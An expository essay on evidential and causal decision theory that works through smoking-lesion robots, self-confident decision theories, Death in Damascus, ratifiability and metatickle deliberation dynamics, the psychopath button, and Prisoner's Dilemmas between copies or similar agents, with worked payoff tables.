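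He admits that these robots are badly designed and says he would prefer an example without this flaw. Another commenter tried to provide one. An agent can attempt a mission that has a 50% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It can first run a computation that lowers its payoff by 10 but will revise the chance of success to 1% or 99%. It should run the computation, which is worth 34.5 on average, while trying blindly is worth −450. The commenter argued that EDT would sometimes have the agent try blindly, because trying would be evidence that it had already computed a 99% chance. Demski replied that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including the fact that it has not yet run the computation. The commenter conceded that the example mostly shows how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT disagree.

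### A robot that CDT misleads

In a reply to Demski's post, Johannes Treutlein kept the robots and the hunter but changed the payoffs. The robots no longer care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover that smokes enjoys it but later becomes terribly ill, so smoking is worthwhile only if the hunter arrives before the illness.

| | The hunter destroys it | The hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
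| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Indifferent robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes is certain to get 10. If the robot follows CDT, however, it gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover and values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains and gets 0. If it follows EDT, it can reason that an indifferent robot would never have a reason to smoke, so smoking would show that it is a smoke-lover. That makes smoking worth about 10, so it smokes.

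Treutlein's conclusion depends on robots smoking only for a reason. If they also smoke at random, as in Demski's version, smoking is good evidence of being a smoke-lover only if smoke-lovers already smoke much more often than other robots. EDT recommends smoking only if the robot is more than 90% sure it is a smoke-lover. In a population where all smoking is random, it would be only 50% sure, and it would abstain under EDT too. So EDT can lead to the good result here but does not guarantee it.

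Another commenter defended CDT's answer with a story about a magic sword that helps good people do heroic things and gives evil people a lifelong itch. If nobody in a kingdom can tell whether they are good or evil, a good person who thinks she may well be evil seems right to leave the sword alone. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroism and infer that she is good, but the robots have no such feelings. The story makes CDT's advice look reasonable given what the robot believes. But EDT can be defended the same way in Demski's case, because a smoke-lover that abstains is also responding sensibly to its beliefs about what smoking would indicate.

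Treutlein blames both failures on an inconsistency in the calculation. The robot assigns probabilities as if it did not know its preferences, but it uses a smoke-lover's utilities even to evaluate the possibility that it is indifferent to smoking. To be consistent, it should evaluate each possibility with the utilities it would have if that possibility were true. Both kinds of robot would then make the same calculation and choose the same act, so the act would be no evidence of which kind a robot was.

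This removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT, but the advice can still be poor because the robot ignores its utility function, the only information that could have shown it which action to prefer. In Demski's version, smoking is now worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50, so even the robots that dislike paying for cigarettes will smoke. In Treutlein's version, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so the smoke-lovers abstain and miss out on 10. The calculations also require a common scale for the utilities of two different kinds of robot.

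Demski suggested a rule that uses some of this information. A robot first updates on an act, then calculates how much better that act is than the alternative, keeping fixed its new opinion about what kind of robot it is. For Demski's smoke-lover, smoking is 10 better than abstaining whatever it believes about the list, so it smokes. Treutlein pointed out that the rule still fails in his own version. If abstaining suggests that the robot is indifferent, the alternative looks like smoking and then falling ill, so abstaining can have the larger advantage. Demski accepted the correction.

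### Acting on what one cannot know about oneself

Isaacs and Levinstein propose a more general remedy in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*. They take the term "luminosity" from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues that only trivial conditions are luminous, meaning knowable whenever they hold. They apply this to everything a decision theory takes as input, which they call the agent's decision situation: her credences, utilities and available acts. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People who think they would rather lose weight than have a snack find themselves eating another cookie. A man who reaches for a $100 bill on the pavement may discover that he can't pick it up because of his bad back.

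Decision theory still applies to these people, because it requires them to have credences and utilities but not to know what they are. But Isaacs and Levinstein think its recommendations are sometimes wrong, and their main example does not involve the dispute between EDT and CDT. Jane's credence that it will rain is ½, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is not ½ and costs her $1 if it is. Given her probabilities, the bet's expected value is 50 cents, so she should accept it according to both theories, even though she is certain to lose $1 because her credence is in fact ½.

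She can even lose money in every possible case. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the two equally likely. For 25 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4. For another 25 cents, she can buy one that pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she gives the first bet a 30% chance of winning and the second a 20% chance, so she buys only the first, which cannot win. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only the second, which cannot win either.

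The remedy is to calculate with the probabilities she would have if she took her actual decision situation for granted. Writing D for that situation, the amended version of EDT gives an act the value

$$V^*(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A, D)\, u(A,S)$$

The same amendment makes CDT's probabilities conditional on D. Isaacs and Levinstein call the amended theories self-confident. Jane does not have to learn D. The theory already uses her actual credences and utilities to select an act, so it can also set aside the possibilities in which they differ. An engineer could build a robot that decides this way even if it is never certain of its own preferences.

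Applied to the two kinds of smoking robot, the amendment gives better results than either standard theory. A smoke-lover now calculates as if it were certain to be a smoke-lover, and so certain that the hunter will destroy it:

| | EDT | CDT | Self-confident EDT and CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's smoke-lover | almost never smokes | smokes | smokes (−90 against −100) |
| Treutlein's smoke-lover | smokes if other smoking is deliberate | abstains | smokes (10 against 0) |

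Demski considered the idea that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could take account of every input to her decision, and that CDT corrects EDT's mistakes when she cannot. The table supports the first claim. The second fails in Treutlein's case, where an agent who could see all her inputs would smoke, but CDT recommends that an agent who cannot see them abstain.

Self-confident EDT also gives better advice to the woman who is 80% sure she desires a cigarette. If she does have the desire, it puts the chance of the lesion at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so it recommends smoking, which has an expected utility of −70, compared with −80 for not smoking. Isaacs and Levinstein show that this advice can even be easier to follow than ordinary EDT's. Their Susan likes any cigarette better than none, but isn't sure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, and she suspects that one of these preferences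 goes with a condition that causes cancer. Someone offers her a Camel. To apply ordinary EDT, she would need to know which preference she associates with the condition, and how strongly. To apply the self-confident version, she only needs to see that, given her preferences, whatever they are, accepting would give her no further evidence of the condition, so she should smoke it.

CDT's recommendations change as well. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is confident that he is not one, but he thinks that anyone who wants all psychopaths dead probably is. If he wants them dead, ordinary CDT recommends pressing. Self-confident CDT takes this preference as given, which makes it likely that pressing would kill him, so it recommends not pressing.

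### Whether the fault lies with EDT

The obvious objection to self-confident theories is that nobody could use them for guidance. Such a theory would have Jane bet her life, for the chance of winning a nickel, that her credences are what they are, even though she expected to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory already fails to provide this kind of guidance. If a woman is confident that it will rain but has no idea how confident she is, EDT and CDT both recommend that she accept an even bet on rain, but she can't tell that they do. This is a fair answer to a causalist who thinks that only EDT requires self-knowledge, since an agent can't check her calculations under either theory without knowing her own credences and utilities.

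But CDT has an advantage over EDT in smoking cases where one act is better in every state that the agent can't affect. A smoke-lover in Demski's version gains 10 by smoking whether or not it is on the list, so its ignorance about itself does no harm under CDT. This ignorance can do harm under EDT, because EDT lets the act change the robot's opinion about what it is. In Treutlein's version, neither act is better in every state, and CDT can also choose wrongly. The objection about introspection is therefore partly an objection to any theory that uses an agent's own credences and utilities, but it applies to EDT in some cases where it doesn't apply to CDT.

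An evidentialist could remove most of that difference by accepting the amendment. This would not settle every dispute with CDT, and Isaacs and Levinstein expect the two self-confident theories to go on competing. Even with the agent's credences and utilities fixed, her act could still be correlated with a lesion that affected how people reason, or with a prediction based on a brain scan. The amended values also may not always exist. If D and the theory together determine what the agent will do, and she is certain that she follows the theory, then the probabilities given any other act are undefined. The same problem arises for programs that know their own code.

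Isaacs and Levinstein's general argument for the amendment also requires an evidentialist to reject some of EDT's advice. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that, when acts are independent of states, an agent should expect to do at least as well if she uses probabilities conditional on the truth about her situation. When acts are evidence about states, this can fail by EDT's own standards, as it does for the evidentialist who would pay not to look into the opaque box. Isaacs and Levinstein respond that probabilities based on more truth are more accurate, and that EDT is irrational if it recommends using less accurate ones, but someone who accepts EDT's advice about the opaque box has no reason to agree.

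She would also have to revise her answer to the charge about typicality. In Newcomb's problem, she could say that P(S|A) rests on everything the agent knows, and that a bystander with the same information would bet the same way. But self-confident EDT uses a fact about the agent that the agent may not know, in which case a bystander with the same evidence would not know it either.

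## Death in Damascus: evidence that changes while one deliberates

A smoker can often tell whether she wants a cigarette before she starts to think about having one, but her opinion about what she will decide changes as she makes up her mind. In some decision problems, each change makes the act she is leaning towards look worse.

Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) illustrates this with the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he will come for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which lists a city and a time and is based on predictions that are nearly always right. He also knows that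 he will die only if he is in that city at that time.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the problem to a woman called Tereza and adds a small cost for the journey. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| She flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time, whichever city she chooses. For EDT, staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. EDT therefore recommends staying, since she will probably die in either city and staying saves the fare.

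CDT's recommendation depends on how likely she thinks she is to flee. If *f* is that probability, her probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98*f*. Staying is better if this is above 0.45, which happens when *f* is above about 0.449. So leaning towards either city makes the other look better, and the two acts are equally good only when *f* is about 0.449.

Khan reports that in James Joyce's version of CDT, deliberation settles at such a point, and that Tereza should flee with probability 0.474 if she has a chance device to make the final choice. Her payoffs give 0.449, though they would give roughly 0.474 if dying in Aleppo counted as 0 rather than −1. A chance device helps only if Death can't foresee its outcome. Schwarz remarks in *Dicing with death* that if Death can predict everything, CDT seems to require indecision while EDT allows any choice, and both theories score 0.

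### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey introduced the concept of ratifiability for decisions like Tereza's in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An act is ratifiable if it is at least as good as the alternatives, supposing one has decided on it. He advised agents to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a formal definition. Let U(B|A) be the value CDT would give to act B if the agent had just learned that she was going to do A:

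$$U(B \mid A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\, u(B,K)$$

An act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least as great as U(B|A) for every alternative B. U(A|A) is EDT's value for A. Unlike EDT, the ratifiability test also evaluates the alternatives using the probabilities conditional on A.

Neither of Tereza's acts passes this test. If she has decided to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 = 8.9 and staying only 0.1. If she has decided to flee, staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it adds $1,000 whatever the agent supposes she has decided.

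Jeffrey hoped that a requirement to choose ratifiable acts would lead evidentialists to two-box without appealing to causes. Skyrms doubts that the requirement avoids causes. To apply the definition of ratifiability, one has to identify states that the agent can't influence, which requires a causal judgement, and anyone who has identified those states can simply use CDT.

Skyrms also shows that an agent can be sure of choosing a ratifiable act if she knows that she will maximise CDT's expected utility once she has finished learning and thinking, and knows how she would break a tie. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows both things is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. Skyrms comments that self-knowledge "flirts with paradox", and he gives the example of a mean demon, which has the same form as Death in Damascus according to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*.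 The infallible demon makes her lose 50 if she chooses the first act and 100 if she chooses the second, and she would have lost nothing by switching. She can't know both things about herself here, because neither act is ratifiable. If she doesn't know how she would break ties, she can still know that she will maximise expected utility, but only if her probabilities for the first and second acts are exactly 2/3 and 1/3.

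### What the agent knows at the end of deliberation

The tickle defence relied on a desire that the agent could feel. Ellery Eells replaced the tickle with a metatickle, which is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause produces both her act and the state she cares about. In Tereza's case, this cause is whatever feature of her mind the predictions in Death's book depend on. He also assumed that the common cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that support the act.

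Let C be the common cause and T the metatickle. Once T is given, C makes no further difference to the act A:

$$P(A \mid C, T) = P(A \mid T)$$

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so A is no evidence for C once T is known. If A was evidence for the state S only by way of C, it follows that

$$P(S \mid A, T) = P(S \mid T)$$

An agent who knows T therefore learns nothing more about S from her act, and EDT agrees with CDT. Jeffrey made a similar argument without mentioning common causes. He argued that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has when she finishes deliberating, so by then she can learn nothing more from her act.

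Jeffrey's later model in *Decision* gives an idea of how much she has to find out. It treats the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's forecast as two draws from the same urn, which holds tickets marked "one box" and "two boxes" in an unknown proportion. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely, so the probability that the predictor drew "two boxes" is 2/3 if she draws it herself and 1/3 if she doesn't. As she deliberates, she becomes surer of the proportion, and her own draw tells her less about the predictor's. If her knowledge of herself is equivalent to having watched *t* draws that all came out "two boxes", the difference between the two probabilities is 1/(*t* + 3). With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing until this difference falls below 0.001, which happens when *t* passes 997. Jeffrey imagines that she reaches this point in a minute, which seems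 quick for so much self-knowledge.

### Skyrms's objection and Huttegger's reply

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent finishes deliberating, and Skyrms argued in the 1980s that an evidentialist may never finish. In Huttegger's reconstruction of the argument, *p* is the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. It rises while two-boxing has the higher value under EDT and falls while one-boxing does. To represent the metatickle, Skyrms assumed that her act becomes weaker evidence about the million as she becomes surer what she will do. The difference between the million's probability given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing therefore shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

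For example, suppose the gap is 3.2*p*(1 − *p*). When she is undecided, the gap is 0.8, the same as with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. One-boxing is then much better, so *p* falls and the gap shrinks. When *p* is about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts have the same value. If *p* fell any further, two-boxing would be better and *p* would rise again. So she stays there, almost sure that she will take one box and, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she began more than about 99.97% sure of it.

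Eells answered that people also feel some urgency to decide, which would push her out of this state. Huttegger objects that urgency is no part of her preferences about the outcomes, so this amounts to a new decision theory. His own answer is to drop the assumption that the gap depends on *p*. She can go on learning about her own attitudes even when the two acts look equally good, so he lets the gap shrink as deliberation continues, whichever way she is leaning. He calls this the independence dynamics, and it has three rules:

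1. If the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, the first probability falls and the second rises.
2. If it is more probable given two-boxing, they move the other way.
3. Once they are equal, they stay equal.

Meanwhile *p* still moves towards whichever act has the higher value. To see the effect, suppose that a predictor is right 90% of the time and that the gap halves at every stage of deliberation:

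| Stage | Probability of the million if she takes one box | If she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 5 | 0.5125 | 0.4875 | $512,500 | $488,500 |
| 9 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 | $500,781 | $500,219 |
| 10 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | $500,391 | $500,609 |

For nine stages she moves towards one-boxing. From the tenth stage on, two-boxing is better, and she moves back until she is certain to take both boxes. The speed of the process doesn't matter, provided that the gap falls below 0.001 before she acts.

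The last line of the table ought to worry an evidentialist. The agent began with a predictor that was right nine times in ten, yet she now expects to take both boxes and gives herself an even chance of finding the million. Huttegger says that the even odds come from a simplification that makes the two probabilities add up to 1. In his full model they vary separately, and he can add a rule that as she becomes certain of two-boxing, she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty. This is more sensible, but the rule is a stipulation. Without it, the model allows her to end up far more hopeful than anyone else who knew the predictor's record would be.

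She is also inconsistent if she can foresee how her deliberation will go. At the start, she would sell for 10 cents a bet that pays $1 if the predictor is wrong. At stage 10, with her mind made up, she would buy it back for 50 cents. A bettor who knew how her deliberation would go could take a sure 40 cents from her. Skyrms uses a similar bet to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in which the probabilities of states given acts change continuously makes EDT and CDT converge from every starting point. His proof uses an infallible predictor, so the probability of an error starts at zero. The 40-cent loss suggests that the inconsistency also arises with fallible predictors, because evidence that an agent can already foresee should not change her mind.

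Huttegger thinks deliberation removes the gap if the agent acts with integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. An agent doesn't meet this condition if she believes that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she could never find out by thinking, and EDT may still recommend that she take one box. Huttegger doesn't consider that belief irrational, but he says it leaves her in a peculiar position because she doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent. Lewis complains that people who don't know their own minds also need advice. Huttegger replies that we should compare the two theories at their best.

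Integrity is easier to lose than this suggests. Brad Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, describes an agent who believes that space aliens interfere with a random 1% of her choices in a way she can't detect. She is fully rational in the other 99%. She never knows that her choice depends only on her beliefs and desires, yet it would be absurd to say that decision theory doesn't apply to her. Because the gap is only 0.001, EDT still recommends one-boxing if she has even a small suspicion that something hidden affects both her choice and the prediction.

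### When independence is not enough

Khan grants Huttegger his assumptions and applies the same dynamics to Tereza. Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and *y* the probability that he is there if she flees. EDT's values then differ by

$$V(\text{stay}) - V(\text{flee}) = 10(x + y) - 9$$

At first *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.99. Khan considers it most plausible that Tereza moves both by the same amount until they meet at 0.5, because both figures reflect Death's reliability and she has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum is then always 1, so staying in Damascus is always better by 1. She ends up certain to stay, which EDT would have recommended without any deliberation.

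The corresponding difference in Newcomb's problem is 1,000,000(*x* − *y*) − 1,000, where *x* and *y* are now the probabilities of the million given one-boxing and two-boxing. The dynamics reduces *x* − *y* to zero, so the agent always ends up two-boxing. Tereza's choice depends instead on the sum *x* + *y*, which doesn't change when *x* and *y* move toward each other by equal steps. She stays if the sum starts above 0.9 and flees if it starts below. Suppose Death finds 99% of the people who stay but only 80% of those who flee. The sum is then 0.81, and she flees for certain.

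She could reach independence in other ways. If she lowers *y* to 0.01 and leaves *x* alone, fleeing is worth 8.9 and staying 0.1. If she raises *x* to 0.99 instead, staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. For her to agree with Joyce's causalist, *x* and *y* would have to meet at exactly 0.45 just as her probability of fleeing reached 0.474. Khan thinks a reconciliation that depends on this looks forced.

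Tereza's final beliefs are also odd. She is sure that she will stay in Damascus, yet she gives herself a 50% chance of surviving, while a bystander who knew her decision and Death's record would give her 1%. The metatickle was meant to answer the complaint that EDT lets an agent infer too much from her act, but here it leads her to exempt herself from a record that covers everyone else. A rule like Huttegger's would remove the exemption by making her certain that Death is in Damascus once she is certain that she will stay. But fleeing would then be worth 9 and staying 0, and she would be as unsettled as the causalist.

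Sobel had already argued in 1986 that independence isn't enough. A man in a cinema would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, and only then, a message flashes on the screen too fast for him to notice, and that he goes to buy some only when the message prompts him. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn. Going for nothing would be very bad, so CDT recommends that he stay in his seat. EDT recommends going. As he deliberates, he becomes more confident that he will go, which makes him more confident that there is popcorn. Even if his act eventually becomes independent of the popcorn, by then his plan to go has made him nearly certain that there is some, so he goes. Sobel thinks the tickle defence looked promising only because philosophers concentrated on problems like Newcomb's, where one act is better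 in every state.

### Slips between deciding and acting

Bas van Fraassen found a case in which one act is better in every state, but deliberation doesn't even produce independence. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves 4 years, and if neither does, each serves 1. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10. So each is better off confessing, whatever the other does.

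Jeffrey had thought that ratifiability gave the right answer here. Once a prisoner supposes that he has decided to confess, he can infer that the other has too, and he learns nothing more from what he then does. Confessing is ratifiable because he would serve 4 years if he confessed and 10 if he didn't. But people sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do. In van Fraassen's version, the influences that might make one prisoner slip are likely to affect the other too.

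Suppose each prisoner slips 1% of the time, doing the opposite of what he decided, and when one slips, the other also slips 90% of the time. One of them knows all his own beliefs and desires, knows that he has decided to confess, and is certain that the other has decided the same. If he stays silent, he must have slipped, so there is a 90% chance that the other also stays silent. If he confesses, that chance is only about 0.1%. Counting years in prison as negative utility, the expected utility of silence under EDT is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, and that of confessing is about −4. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, because silence has the higher expected utility given that he has decided to confess. A similar calculation shows that silence is ratifiable. Under CDT, the chance that the other stays silent is 1% whichever act he chooses, so the expected utility is −3.96 for confessing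 and −9.91 for silence.

More self-knowledge wouldn't help him, because he already has all there is. His beliefs, desires and decision screen off the other prisoner's decision from his own. The slip comes afterwards and has a different cause, which his act can still reveal. It doesn't matter much that slips are rare, because EDT compares what each act would indicate if he did it, and a slip would be strong evidence however unlikely it was.

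Eells and Elliott Sober answered that a rational agent must believe that any slips are random with respect to the outcome. If he thought that his act would conform to the correlation whatever he decided, there would be no point in deciding. Armendt agrees that deciding would then be pointless, but points out that this covers only extreme cases. The prisoner above carries out his decisions 99% of the time, so he has good reason to think carefully about them. Eells and Sober also suggested that decision theory applies to such problems only to a degree, and that EDT goes wrong only to the degree that decision theory doesn't apply. Armendt replies that EDT still fails in problems to which decision theory applies to a considerable degree.

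The evidentialist may do better to give the answer Ahmed gave to van Fraassen's smoking case. If the prisoner is really choosing whether to try to confess, trying is no evidence that he will slip, and EDT recommends trying. This answer rescues EDT by changing what counts as an option, and it does not require the prisoner to know himself any better.

Sobel also questions how realistic the case is. A stroke might stop someone from confessing, and a truth drug might make him confess against his will, but it is hard to see why these things should happen to both prisoners or neither. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, since ratifiability is about the final decision. Sobel still accepts that the case is possible, which is enough to refute a general rule. Jeffrey gave up the rule too, saying in *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". He also argues there that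 Newcomb problems are not real decisions, because the agent is only finding out how her mind is already made up.

### The psychopath button

The button that kills all psychopaths, on which Isaacs and Levinstein tested self-confident CDT, comes from Andy Egan, who directed it against CDT. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz assumes that you want psychopaths dead unless you are one, that you are confident you aren't, and that you believe only a psychopath would press. He gives these utilities:

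| | You are a psychopath | You are not |
|---|---|---|
| You press | −90 | 10 |
| You do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If you are 95% sure that you are not a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 and seems to recommend it. EDT values pressing at −90, because pressing would show that you are a psychopath. Most people find EDT's advice more sensible.

Schwarz denies that a reflective agent who follows CDT would press. If pressing were rational and you knew that you were rational, you would know that you were going to press, and you could not then be confident that you were not a psychopath. You can also tell which way you are leaning. As you come closer to pressing, you should think it more likely that you are a psychopath, and by the time you have decided to press, CDT favours doing nothing. If you decide to do nothing, your confidence returns and pressing looks better again. The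 only stable state is indecision, in which you are 10% inclined to press and 90% inclined not to. You then think there is a 10% chance that you are a psychopath, so the expected value of pressing is 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

Ahmed argues that CDT must still prefer pressing the button to doing nothing. His argument adds a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, but which non-psychopaths would press as readily as anyone. CDT prefers the second button to doing nothing, and when you must press one of the two, it prefers the first because that saves the fee. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the first button depends on your other options. If you must press one of the two, you should expect to press the first, conclude that you are a psychopath, and value pressing it at −90. In Egan's case, you are undecided and value it at 0. Ahmed's comparison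 would work only if your beliefs about yourself stayed the same when your options changed.

Ahmed also asks how you can be 90% confident of doing nothing when you are indifferent between the two acts, and whether you have then given up your agency. Schwarz is not very worried, since someone with two equally good options can settle on one and be confident that she will take it. He adds that some process below the level of reasoning may have to make the final choice, so you control how inclined you are to press but not whether you press. This is a considerable concession, because someone who asks whether to press the button wants to know what to do, and CDT now recommends only a degree of inclination to press.

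Schwarz's defence also weakens a causalist's complaint that EDT is presumptuous. His reflective causalist notices that she is inclined to press the button and infers that she may be a psychopath, so she too treats her own choice as evidence about a fact she cannot influence. Unlike the evidentialist, she then uses this new opinion of herself to evaluate both acts. She also depends more on self-prediction, because her inclination changes the values CDT assigns to the two acts, but not the values EDT assigns.

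Armendt thinks CDT can do without this. He discusses a problem with three options and a reliable predictor who has forecast only whether the agent will choose C:

| | The predictor forecast C | The predictor did not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. But if the agent begins with a probability of 0.6 that the predictor forecast C, CDT values A at 3.4, C at 3.2 and B at 2.4, so it recommends A. Eells and William Harper took this as a fault in CDT. Armendt says that she should choose A, and that ratifiability is a flawed standard when it conflicts with expected utility. He agrees that an agent who learns something from her deliberation should use it, but he doesn't think CDT is at fault if she learns nothing. He and Schwarz therefore nearly agree about an agent who can see what she is about to do. As she settles on A, she becomes nearly certain that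 the predictor did not forecast C, and CDT then recommends B.

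## The Prisoner's Dilemma: one's own choice as evidence about other agents

Death's appointment book contains predictions about Tereza. In the Prisoner's Dilemma nobody has to predict anything, and if a player's choice is evidence, it is evidence about what someone else will decide. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other is doing. These are one player's utilities, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed:

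| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. But if both defect they get 1 each, and if both cooperate they get 3 each. Let *p* be the probability that the other cooperates given that she does, and *q* the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. EDT's values are

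$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 3p$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = 4q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 3q$$

EDT therefore recommends cooperating when *p* − *q* is greater than 1/3, regardless of how likely the other player is to cooperate overall. If a player is 90% sure that the other will cooperate but thinks her own choice is no evidence about his, both theories recommend defecting.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. Each of his prisoners may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his thousand. As in Newcomb's problem, a prisoner can't affect whether he gets the million. The only difference is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice rather than on a prediction.

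Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction could come after the choice, as long as the choice had no effect on it. Nobody has to make the prediction, provided the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

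Another person is probably a poor replica of the agent, but a poor replica may be enough. Lewis averages the agent's probability that the replica will match him if he takes the thousand and his probability that it will match him if he doesn't. EDT favours leaving the thousand when this average is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller sum divided by the larger. For Lewis's prisoners the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. The game in the table has the same structure, since each player either takes 1 for herself or gives 3 to the other. There *r* is 1/3, so the average must be above 2/3, which is equivalent to *p* − *q* being above 1/3.

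Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did. He used the comparison to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter, because he thought Prisoners' Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life".

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. He also argues that, if the predictor is treated as a second player, the only versions of Newcomb's problem that are Prisoner's Dilemmas are those in which both players prefer a correct prediction of one-boxing to a correct prediction of two-boxing.

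### Twins that run the same program

The agent has to assume least when the other player is an exact copy. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program running on two computers with the same input and no contact between them, and the agent knows this. Whatever one copy does, the other does too, so *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. Under EDT, the expected value of cooperating is 3 and that of defecting is 1.

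The charge about typicality doesn't apply here, because the program isn't using statistics about other agents. More self-knowledge wouldn't change EDT's advice either, unless the program learned in advance what it was going to do. A program that notices an inclination to defect still knows that if it cooperates, its copy will too.

CDT recommends defecting even here. If the program gives its copy a 10% chance of cooperating, CDT values cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 1.3, although the program knows that it would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A causalist can answer that CDT's values compare the two acts while holding the copy's choice fixed, and don't forecast what the program will get. She doesn't have to claim that she is an exception. She can fully expect her copy to defect when she does, and deny that this is a reason to cooperate. But her comparison gives weight to outcomes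 in which the copies choose differently, which the set-up rules out.

Leslie (1991) imagines a double of himself in the other half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way over here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says that although it isn't true causation, it is just as good for making sure things get done. He complains that Lewis doesn't accept the force of Lewis's own points about replicas.

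The guarantee depends on the copies getting the same input. If one sees a red light and the other a blue one, they will still choose alike as long as the program ignores colour when deciding. But if one sees a light that means "your copy has already chosen" and the other sees no light, they may reason differently. The program then has to estimate how closely the two choices are connected, as a person does when the other player is only similar to her.

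### A player who is merely similar

Suppose a woman assigns probability *s* to the other player thinking so much like her that they are certain to choose alike. Otherwise, his choice is independent of hers, and he cooperates with probability *c*. Then *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c* and *q* = (1 − *s*)*c*, so *p* − *q* = *s*. With the payoffs in the table, EDT recommends cooperating only if *s* is greater than 1/3. With Lewis's payoffs, the threshold is 1/1000.

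She might instead treat her own choice as a single observation of how people behave, like a draw from Jeffrey's urn. If every proportion of cooperators seems equally likely to her, the probability that the other player cooperates is 2/3 given that she cooperates and 1/3 given that she defects. Both acts are then worth 2, so EDT is indifferent. Once she has watched even one other person play, the difference between the two probabilities falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and EDT recommends defecting.

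This is a good reply to the charge about typicality. If an evidentialist considers herself one person among many, the more she already knows about the others, the less she can learn about them from her own choice. With good statistics about a game with ordinary stakes, she will therefore defect against a stranger. To cooperate, she needs a reason to think this particular player resembles her more than people in general do.

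Knowing that both players are rational does not by itself make one player's choice evidence about the other's. If rational players defect, as Lewis thinks, then a player who knows that both are rational already expects the other to defect. If she cooperated, that would suggest a lapse on her part, and it would be evidence about him only if their lapses were connected, like the slips of van Fraassen's two prisoners. Lewis mentions Lawrence Davis, who thought that partners should cooperate if they are alike in being rational, but Davis's argument works only if she is still unsure what a rational player would do.

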